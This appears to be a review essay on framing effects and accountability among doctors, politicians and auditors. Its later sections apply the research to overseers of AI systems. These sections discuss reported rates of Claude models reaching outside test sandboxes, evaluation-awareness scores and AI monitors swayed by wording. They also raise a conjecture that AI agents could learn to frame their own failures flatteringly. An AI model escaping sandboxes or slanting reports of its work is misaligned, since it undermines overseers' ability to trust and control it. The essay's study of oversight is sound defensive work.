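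These conditions matter because people prefer to satisfy an audience with as little effort as possible. A junior doctor who knows that her consultant likes to operate can simply recommend surgery. If she has already recommended it, she will look for arguments to support it. If the consultant will look only at the result, she has less reason to examine how she used the evidence, because a careless decision that turns out well will satisfy him. But if she hasn't committed herself and can't guess what he thinks, her best preparation is to imagine the objections he might raise, and some may change her mind.

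In an interview with Government Executive (2017), Tetlock called this arrangement "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience." He added that people must respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* (2026) argues that responsibility also has to be clear. A teacher who can say that the model suggested the answer, or that no policy says who checks it, may hardly feel accountable.

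*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (2019), a review of 266 experiments, is more positive and lists many benefits for individual decisions. The most common finding was that accountable people take longer to decide, but this may not help with framing, since extra time for reflection didn't help Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants.

*Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022) explains that accountability reduces a bias only if the bias comes from overlooking relevant information or paying too little attention to one's own reasoning. Framing effects may have neither cause. A physician who has read only survival rates may have considered every number on the page carefully. The page doesn't give mortality rates, so she will consider them only if she thinks to calculate them. Accountability could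 prompt her to do so, but only if she imagines a critic who would ask about the deaths.

### When the biased answer is the easiest to defend

Accountability can also make a bias worse. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) proposed a framework for predicting when accountability will reduce a bias, increase it or have no effect.

The wording of a problem can supply an argument as well as an impression. Suppose a surgeon has to defend her choice in the lung cancer problem to a hospital committee. If everyone has read the mortality figures, she can justify radiation by pointing to the patients who die during or just after surgery. If everyone has read the survival figures, she can justify surgery by pointing to the extra patients alive after five years. Both arguments are honest and easy to make, so a surgeon who worries about criticism may follow the frame more closely than one who doesn't.

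An audience that judges results could have a similar influence in the disease problem. An official who expects the newspapers to report "400 dead" has a reason to gamble on saving everyone, while one who expects "200 saved" can safely choose the sure programme. If the public responds to frames, an official who wants its approval has an incentive to respond to them too.

An experiment with advertising staff shows that accountable professionals do adapt to their audience. In *Do the Right Thing* (1999), account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. The experiment didn't test equivalent descriptions, but it illustrates how hard it is to make people at work accountable to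 an audience whose views they don't know, since most have a good idea of what their manager or client wants to hear.

### Asking people for their reasons

Most laboratory tests of accountability and framing have only asked people to give reasons for their choices. In 1991, Paul Miller and Nancy Fagley gave participants the disease problem and several choices between money gambles. They showed each participant only one frame of each problem and asked half of the participants for reasons. The frame significantly affected choices only among participants who had not been asked for reasons.

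LeBoeuf and Shafir point out that the results for individual problems are less clear. Two problems showed a framing effect among people who gave no rationale. Another showed an effect only among people who gave one. Several problems showed no effect in either group, so those problems could not be used to test whether giving a rationale reduces it.

Kazuhisa Takemura's two experiments seem to conflict. In the 1994 experiment, participants who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 experiment, 54% of those who justified their choices took the gamble in the gain frame and 81% took it in the loss frame. That is a gap of 27 percentage points and an odds ratio of 3.6 (d = 0.71), slightly larger than the effect in large replications of the disease problem among people who don't have to justify their choices. Takemura didn't count this as a framing effect because it was not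 a full reversal.

Winston Sieck and Frank Yates's 1997 experiment with the 50-minute wait is also hard to interpret. Giving reasons reduced the effect in only some problems, and about three quarters of the typical gap remained in the disease problem. During the long wait, people may have thought of other ways to describe the problem, or they may just have forgotten the original wording.

Keith Stanovich and Richard West wrote in 1998 that earlier work had shown that giving a rationale reduces framing effects. Yet two studies, from 1987 and 1990, had asked all their participants for reasons and still found framing effects. Neither had a comparison group that wasn't asked for reasons, so they couldn't show whether the effects were smaller than usual.

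LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a larger test with the 365 Princeton students and seven problems described earlier. For each problem, they asked half of the students to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice" and the other half only to choose. Across all the students, the frame shifted choices by 40 points in the disease problem, 29 points in a choice between money gambles and 24 points in the lung cancer problem. Giving reasons did not significantly reduce the effect in any of the seven problems.

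If giving reasons had halved the framing effect, the test on the disease problem alone would have had only about a 60% chance of detecting it. But at least one of the seven tests would very likely have detected a reduction that large, so the study is fairly good evidence that giving brief reasons doesn't halve the effect in general.

In the lung cancer problem, giving reasons seemed to strengthen the framing effect. The frame significantly affected students who explained their choice but not those who only chose, and the difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.02). We would expect this if the frame supplies the easiest argument. However, at least one result this strong would appear by chance in about 13% of studies with seven such tests, and LeBoeuf and Shafir give this finding little weight.

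These experiments mostly tested a weak form of accountability. Nobody was going to question the students about their reasons, and they had no reputation to protect. The results are therefore little guide to what happens when an expert must defend a decision to a respected and unpredictable reviewer. They are more relevant to the common office practice of writing the reason for a decision in a box on a form. A physician can fill in that box with whatever argument she has already drawn from the frame.

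### Politicians and their voters

Politicians are accountable in a stronger sense, because voters can remove them. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared them with non-politicians. The politicians were at least as prone to common biases as the non-politicians, and gain and loss frames strongly affected their choices about risk.

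The politicians also held on more firmly than other citizens to policies presented as the status quo, and were more likely to keep investing in a project because they had already spent money on it. Accountability may contribute to this continued investment, since abandoning a project means admitting that the earlier spending was a mistake. Tetlock warns about this kind of pressure to justify past decisions. But politicians differ from other citizens in many ways, including ambition and confidence, so the comparison can't show that accountability caused any of these results.

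Sheffer and Loewen (2019), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, tested accountability more directly. They gave 440 serving local politicians in the United States a modified version of the disease problem, and the frame again shifted the politicians' choices. Reminding the politicians that the decision was public and could have electoral consequences made them more willing to take risks, but only if they wanted to run for re-election.

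An increase in risk-taking is different from a change in the framing effect. In this invented example, each reminder raises the average share of politicians who gamble by 10 percentage points:

| | Gain frame | Loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| Reminder affects both frames equally | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Reminder affects only the gain frame | 50% | 60% | 10 points |
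| Reminder affects only the loss frame | 30% | 80% | 50 points |

The reminder leaves the framing effect unchanged in the second row, reduces it in the third and increases it in the fourth. Sheffer and Loewen's conclusion is about the overall taste for risk and is compatible with all three results, so it does not support the idea that public scrutiny protects politicians from framing.

Such protection would also be hard to detect with 440 people. If Sheffer and Loewen had divided them evenly between the two frames, with and without the reminder, each of the four groups would have had 110. If the reminder halved a typical 25-point gap, a study of that size would detect the difference only about 28% of the time, and less often if the analysis included only politicians who wanted to run again.

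The link with re-election makes it more plausible that politicians were responding to the prospect of facing voters. But Sheffer and Loewen could not randomly assign politicians to want another term. Those who do may be younger or more ambitious, and that may be why they respond differently to the reminder. It is also unclear why accountability would encourage gambling. Politicians may find it easier to tell voters that they tried to save everyone than that they accepted that some people would die.

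### Regulators, accountants and groups

Professionals sometimes make better judgments when they expect to justify them. Accountable Governance, a research project at Utrecht University, describes an experiment in which professional regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. The regulators' results suggest that accountability can make people take more time, remember the information more accurately and avoid recency bias, the tendency to give too much weight to what they read last. The 2024 review *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reports that accountability also made professional accountants rely less on mental shortcuts in a financial judgment.

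Recency bias resembles framing in that the same facts lead to different judgments depending on how they are presented. But recency bias comes from neglecting early evidence, which a regulator can correct by rereading the file, so accountability should reduce it. The regulators' results are less relevant to a file that describes every outcome in the same frame, because rereading it repeats the frame.

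People deciding in a group usually have to give each other reasons, which is a mild form of accountability. Milch and colleagues (2008) compared individuals with pre-existing groups that discussed the problem before deciding. In a risky choice, the framing effect was similar for groups and individuals. Discussion, like advice from a colleague, is unlikely to correct a frame unless someone has seen the facts in another form or thinks to restate them.

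### Judging the process or the outcome

An organisation can hold experts accountable for how they make a decision or for how well it turns out. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* describes an experiment by Marko Pitesa and Stefan Thau that compared the two. Participants made simulated investments on behalf of someone else. Some expected to explain how they had reached their decision, and others expected to explain the outcome they anticipated. Those who expected to explain their process made fewer risky investments that were likely to profit them at the other person's expense than those who expected to explain the outcome.

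This experiment tested selfishness, not framing, but it shows that the two kinds of accountability can have opposite effects on the same decision, so a manager can't assume that every kind of scrutiny will help. Outcomes are also a poor test of whether an expert resisted a frame. In the disease problem, the gamble fails two times out of three, no matter how carefully the official thought about it. A reviewer who sees only the result would praise some officials who followed the frame and blame others who ignored it.

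Process accountability has limits too. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter Tetlock wrote with two colleagues, reviews the experiments that favour process accountability but also identifies blind spots in that research. Experts may learn to document a good process without following it. A physician might write that she "considered the risks and benefits" after reading only a favourable description of both.

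The best-supported form of accountability is still the one Lerner and Tetlock described, in which experts learn before reading the file that a respected reviewer with unknown views will ask how they reached their decision. The evidence for it comes from other kinds of judgment, so it is not yet clear whether it also reduces framing effects. It would probably help most if the reviewer had seen the same facts framed differently. A surgeon who has read only survival rates, but knows that her reviewer has the mortality table, can expect a question about the deaths. To prepare, she has to work out the mortality rates herself.

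## Would technically trained overseers of AI systems be protected?

Technical training alone would probably not protect overseers of AI systems from framing effects. No published experiment seems to have given overseers equivalent descriptions of the same AI behaviour and compared their decisions, so this conclusion relies on evidence from other groups. An overseer could be a safety researcher who reads test results before a company releases a model, an engineer who approves an AI agent's changes to a program, or another AI model that checks the agent's work.

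### Surveys of AI researchers

The closest evidence on people with relevant training comes from forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues about when machines would reach various milestones. Some gave the year by which a milestone would have a given chance, such as 50%, of being reached. Others gave the chance that it would be reached within a given number of years, and their answers tended to imply later dates.

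In an earlier round of the survey, in 2016, researchers were asked when machines would have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task, and their median answer was 40 years. But when they were asked for the chance of this happening within 40 years, their median answer was 30%.

These two questions are close to equivalent, because someone who answers "40 years" to the first should answer "50%" to the second. The match isn't perfect, since the numbers in each question could serve as hints. A researcher asked about the next 10, 20 and 50 years may assume those are sensible periods to consider. Still, the form of the question made a difference of 20 percentage points among people who work with probabilities for a living.

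A much larger gap in the 2024 paper comes from questions that are not equivalent. The researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. These answers are inconsistent if read literally, because an occupation is made up of tasks and so shouldn't take 69 years longer to automate. But the question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and probably made people think about parts of a job that the word "task" doesn't bring to mind. This is closer to emphasis framing, so the 69 years shouldn't be quoted as the size of an equivalence framing effect among AI experts.

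The forecasts are out of date after three years of rapid progress, though that doesn't affect the comparison between questions. A more serious limitation is that the forecasters had little data, whereas an overseer often has a measured failure rate. Some of the evidence on physicians suggests that wording matters most to people without a settled view. If so, wording may affect overseers less than it affected the forecasters in these surveys.

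Framing may also affect how much people rely on an AI system. In *The Role of Heuristics and Biases During Complex Choices*, Gurney, Miller and Pynadath (2023) had 400 online participants search for the best setting of two dials, first alone and then with an AI helper that controlled one dial. Some participants tried to gain points, and others tried to lose as few as possible. Gurney and colleagues conclude that some participants, particularly in the loss frame, trusted the helper too much and got worse results. The participants were laypeople working with a simple program, and their task did not include judging whether it was safe.

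### One set of test results in several wordings

Overseers regularly read figures that could be worded in more than one way. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, after testing how it behaved in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports how often the new model and two others used files or credentials from outside it. The first row of this table gives those rates, and the other rows follow by arithmetic:

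| | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used something from outside | 3.1% | 3.3% | 39% |
| Used nothing from outside | 96.9% | 96.7% | 61% |
| Mythos 5.2's rate is lower by | | 0.2 points | 35.9 points |
| Relative reduction with Mythos 5.2 | | 6% | 92% |

The first row draws attention to the failures and may lead the reader to ask what happened in the 3.1%. The second makes the two newest models look almost perfect, and makes even Mythos 5 sound as if it usually behaved well. "A 92% reduction" suggests that Anthropic has nearly solved the problem, but omits that Opus 5.5 already had almost the same rate.

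The data hardly support the steady progress since Opus 5.5 that "a 6% reduction" suggests. Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, reports that Anthropic's sandbox test had more than 1,700 scenarios. In a set of that size, 3.1% is about 53 scenarios and 3.3% is about 56, and chance could easily produce a difference of three.

An overseer who knows all three failure rates can calculate everything else in the table, so the first two rows are a clean case of attribute framing. The relative reductions alone omit the baseline, as they do in drug trials. If overseers respond as the Geneva doctors did, they will think more highly of Mythos 5.2 after reading "92% fewer" than after reading any of the failure rates.

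Rewording a result correctly also requires knowing exactly what the testers counted. Shortening the second row to "stayed inside the sandbox in 96.9% of scenarios" would probably make it false. O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases in Anthropic's test. A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, explains that Anthropic measured whether a model reached or tried to reach outside, whether it used what it found there, and whether it did so without reasonable authorisation. For the newer models, the first rate was 21% to 32% and the third was 0.6% to 1.6%. The 3.1% falls between them, which is consistent with it counting every use of an outside resource, authorised or not.

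A company could therefore truthfully report a rate near 1% or one near 30% from the same test. The two rates count different events, so they aren't equivalent descriptions, and an overseer who reacts differently to them is responding to different facts. But the choice between them matters more than the choice between 3.1% and 96.9%, and an overseer given only one of the two rates can't calculate the other.

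Anthropic's figures on test awareness are just as easy to reword wrongly. In an automated audit, Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more out of 10 for awareness of being tested in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the scale, on which a score of 6 or more means that the awareness affected something the model did, and a score from 2 to 5 covers weaker signs. It would be wrong to reword the 43% figure as "no sign of awareness in 57% of transcripts", because the 57% includes any transcripts that scored from 2 to 5. cheema argues that Anthropic's wording and partial disclosure leave the true rate of awareness unclear.

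Readers can sometimes convert a result from the format in the source into others. Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5, and calls this "a 10.2% relative increase." The same difference is also a rise of 8.3 percentage points, or a 44% fall in the share of vulnerabilities missed (from 18.7% to 10.4%). The last version sounds the most impressive, and someone worried about attackers using the model might find it the most alarming.

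Pogorelec also reports that the publicly available version of the model, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early testing. Readers can't convert this figure because they don't know how many requests the predecessor blocked. Without also knowing how many of those were harmless, an overseer can't tell whether the drop is a small convenience or a large change in what gets through.

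### AI models as overseers

Companies increasingly use AI models to check the work of other AI models. If the checking model is also swayed by wording, replacing people with it won't remove the framing effect.

Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, found that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, rated an item as more effective when a description presented its features positively. They argue that a language model has no feelings about losses, so it may have learned the effect from patterns in human writing. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the result is weak evidence about the models companies use now.

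In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) studied Jev, a model that returns a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text. They cite other researchers who have tested how well Jev detects alignment failures in other models' outputs, which is an overseer's job.

Imperatrice and colleagues collected 2,000 responses to choices between a sure outcome and a gamble with the same average result. Half used a classic framing problem and half an edited version, in both frames and with the options in both orders. Jev chose the sure option almost every time:

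| | Chose the sure option, gain frame | Chose the sure option, loss frame | Change in the probability given to the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic problem | 100% | 97% | up 34 points |
| Edited problem | 100% | 100% | down 11 points |

Jev's choices are much less susceptible to framing than people's, but its probabilities still shift with the frame. In the classic problem, the model's reported confidence implies that its probability of choosing the gamble rose from about 5% in the gain frame to about 40% in the loss frame, just short of the level at which its choice would flip.

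This matters when software acts on the probabilities. Suppose a company sends a case to a human reviewer whenever the model assigns the riskier option a probability of at least 20%. In the classic problem, the loss frame would trigger a review and the gain frame would not, although the same option had the higher probability in both frames.

The edited problem moved the probabilities in the opposite direction, so an engineer couldn't correct for the frame by subtracting a fixed amount. The reversal could also mean that the model had partly learned the classic version from its training data. Jev was even more inconsistent in a different task, which asked whether a person was more likely to have an occupation or to have that occupation and also belong to an activist group. It was right in all 500 responses to the well-known version and wrong in all 500 responses to an edited one. An AI overseer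 that passes the textbook framing test may therefore still be influenced by the wording of an unfamiliar report.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tested three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) on moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. They had the scenarios rewritten in ways meant to preserve the facts, and counted how often a model's decision flipped. They also counted flips after a plain paraphrase, which shows how unstable the models were under any rewording:

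| Kind of rewriting | Flips after reframing | Flips after plain paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals to a different value | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Stresses short-term or long-term results | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid wording | 9–17% | 11–19% |

The flip rate averaged 28.6% across the reframed versions and about 18% across the paraphrases, so most of the instability was not due to framing. The difference comes mainly from the first kind of rewriting, which roughly doubled the flip rate. Vivid wording had no more effect than a paraphrase.

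However, few of Hwang and colleagues' rewritings are strictly equivalent. One example turns "a post with harmful ideology" into either "a post unsafe for people" or "a contested idea raising an open debate." A human judge could reasonably think these describe different posts. They also designed each reframing to oppose the model's original decision, which a paraphrase doesn't do. The comparison therefore shows how far a determined writer could push a model and overstates the effect of ordinary differences in wording. The models are also far weaker than the best ones of late 2026, although Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger and closed models.

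Existing methods that add instructions to the prompt or adjust the model's internal activity increased the number of flips. Hwang and colleagues' own method reduced flips for all three kinds of rewriting. It ties decisions to a stable set of values and removes the parts of the model's internal activity that respond most to the framing. However, it requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model from someone else doesn't have.

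Unlike a person, an AI overseer that starts afresh each time has no first answer to stay consistent with. A company can therefore submit the same report twice, once with failure rates and once with success rates, and send the case to a person if the verdicts or probabilities differ. The company should also swap the order of the options. In one of Imperatrice and colleagues' tests, about reducing risks, Jev chose the better option 99.6% of the time in one order and 65.6% in the other, a far bigger difference than any effect of framing on its choices. Neither 2026 paper tested double submission as a remedy, but it costs little and doesn't depend on the model detecting the frame.

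### Advantages that physicians and accountants often lack

Overseers' most obvious advantage is skill with numbers, but that skill did little to protect the accountants from framing. It may help more with test results than with the disease problem, because a failure rate is a single feature, like an exam score. However, the Geneva doctors' results are a reason not to count on it.

Access to the raw data should help more. A physician reading a trial report can't recount the deaths, but an overseer with a test's logs can write a short program to count every failure and report the result in any format. The overseer can also check what the testers counted, which would have revealed the difference between reaching outside a sandbox and using what is inside it.

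The amount of data limits how much of it overseers can check themselves. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to spend one minute on each flagged transcript. The people responsible for such a search can check a sample, but for the rest they depend on how a model classified and described the transcripts.

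Overseers can also decide in advance what result would be unacceptable. If the rule is that a model must not use outside resources in more than 5% of scenarios, the model passes whether the report says it used them in 3.1% of scenarios or didn't use them in 96.9%. Physicians have treatment guidelines that work in a similar way, but an AI company can write a rule for almost any behaviour it measures.

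Such a rule must be definite and set before the results arrive. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the company's second threshold for biological risk, but complains that it is unclear what higher number would have crossed it. Graders in one exercise estimated that reproducing the participants' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The increase can be described as 6.6 days or 79%, and without a fixed limit an overseer has to decide how serious it sounds.

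Even with a definite rule, wording can affect the outcome in two ways. The person setting the limit may choose a different number when thinking about "95% compliance" than when thinking about "5% failures." The choice of measure can also decide the outcome. Under a 5% limit, the newer Claude models would pass if the measure were unauthorised use of outside resources, but fail if it were reaching outside at all.

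Fixed report formats are probably the most practical of these protections. AI companies repeat many of the same tests on each new model, so a company or regulator could require a standard table that gives the number of scenarios, failures and successes, and the previous model's results on the same test. Even if readers only blend their reactions to the different figures, the table stops the writer from choosing a different format for each result.

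The kind of decision overseers make may also protect them. A physician often chooses for one patient, while someone who approves a model for release is in effect setting a policy for millions of uses. Framing effects seem to disappear when a choice will be repeated many times, but repetition would not help if a single failure could be serious enough to outweigh everything else.

### Where overseers are worse placed

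The failures that worry overseers most are rare, and writers have the most freedom to make a change look large or small when the event is rare. Suppose one model does something seriously harmful in 3 of every 10,000 tasks, and its successor does so in 1 of every 10,000. A writer could accurately call this a fall of 0.02 percentage points, a rise in safe conduct from 99.97% to 99.99%, or a cut of two thirds. In medicine, the absolute figure is usually the better guide for a single patient. For an AI system, the relative figure may be more useful, because a company whose model performs 10 million tasks a day would see 1,000 harmful acts a day instead of 3,000. Overseers therefore can't rely on a simple rule such as "ignore relative reductions", because they need to know how often people will use the model.

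Tests may miss such events entirely. A test of 1,700 independent scenarios would find no harmful act about 60% of the time for the first model and about 84% of the time for the second, so a report could easily give 0% for both. 杨 reports that when Anthropic combined several safeguards, the rate of unauthorised use fell to 0% for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model faced about 1,700 scenarios, zero cases would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 570. "0%" and "no cases in 1,700 scenarios" describe the same result, but "0%" is easier to read as "this never happens", and fuzzy-trace theory predicts that readers would act on that interpretation.

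Feedback is also slow. The fourth of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because an earlier search had missed a set of transcripts. Anyone who had judged those tests harmless in the meantime would have had no sign that they were wrong. Like bankruptcy judges, overseers never learn whether different wording would have changed their decision.

The reports overseers read also tend to come from an interested party, so favourable wording is poor evidence of a good result. Most published safety tests come from the company that built the model, and outside evaluators don't always have full control over their wording either. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests AI models, discloses in its summary of an evaluation of Mythos 5.2 that it wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final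 version. This doesn't show that Anthropic changed any frame. METR's approval would mainly guard against false statements, but an editor can replace a failure rate with a success rate without making anything false.

An AI agent that reports on its own work may come to favour flattering frames, even if its developers did not intend it to. It might write that 97 of 100 checks passed or that three of the 100 failed. If the people who rate its reports during training give higher marks to those that sound successful, training could make the favourable wording more common. The overseer would then receive a true report in a frame that earlier readers had unknowingly selected for its effect on them. This is a conjecture, and no study cited here has measured which frames AI agents choose when they describe their own failures.

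Auditors are probably the best comparison among the professions that researchers have tested. Like overseers, they judge whether controls are adequate from records that the client has largely prepared, and they rarely find out about the errors they missed. In Emby and Finley's experiment, the wording had less effect on auditors who rated each piece of evidence first. An overseer could do the same by counting the failures in the log, or in a random sample of it, before reading the agent's summary.
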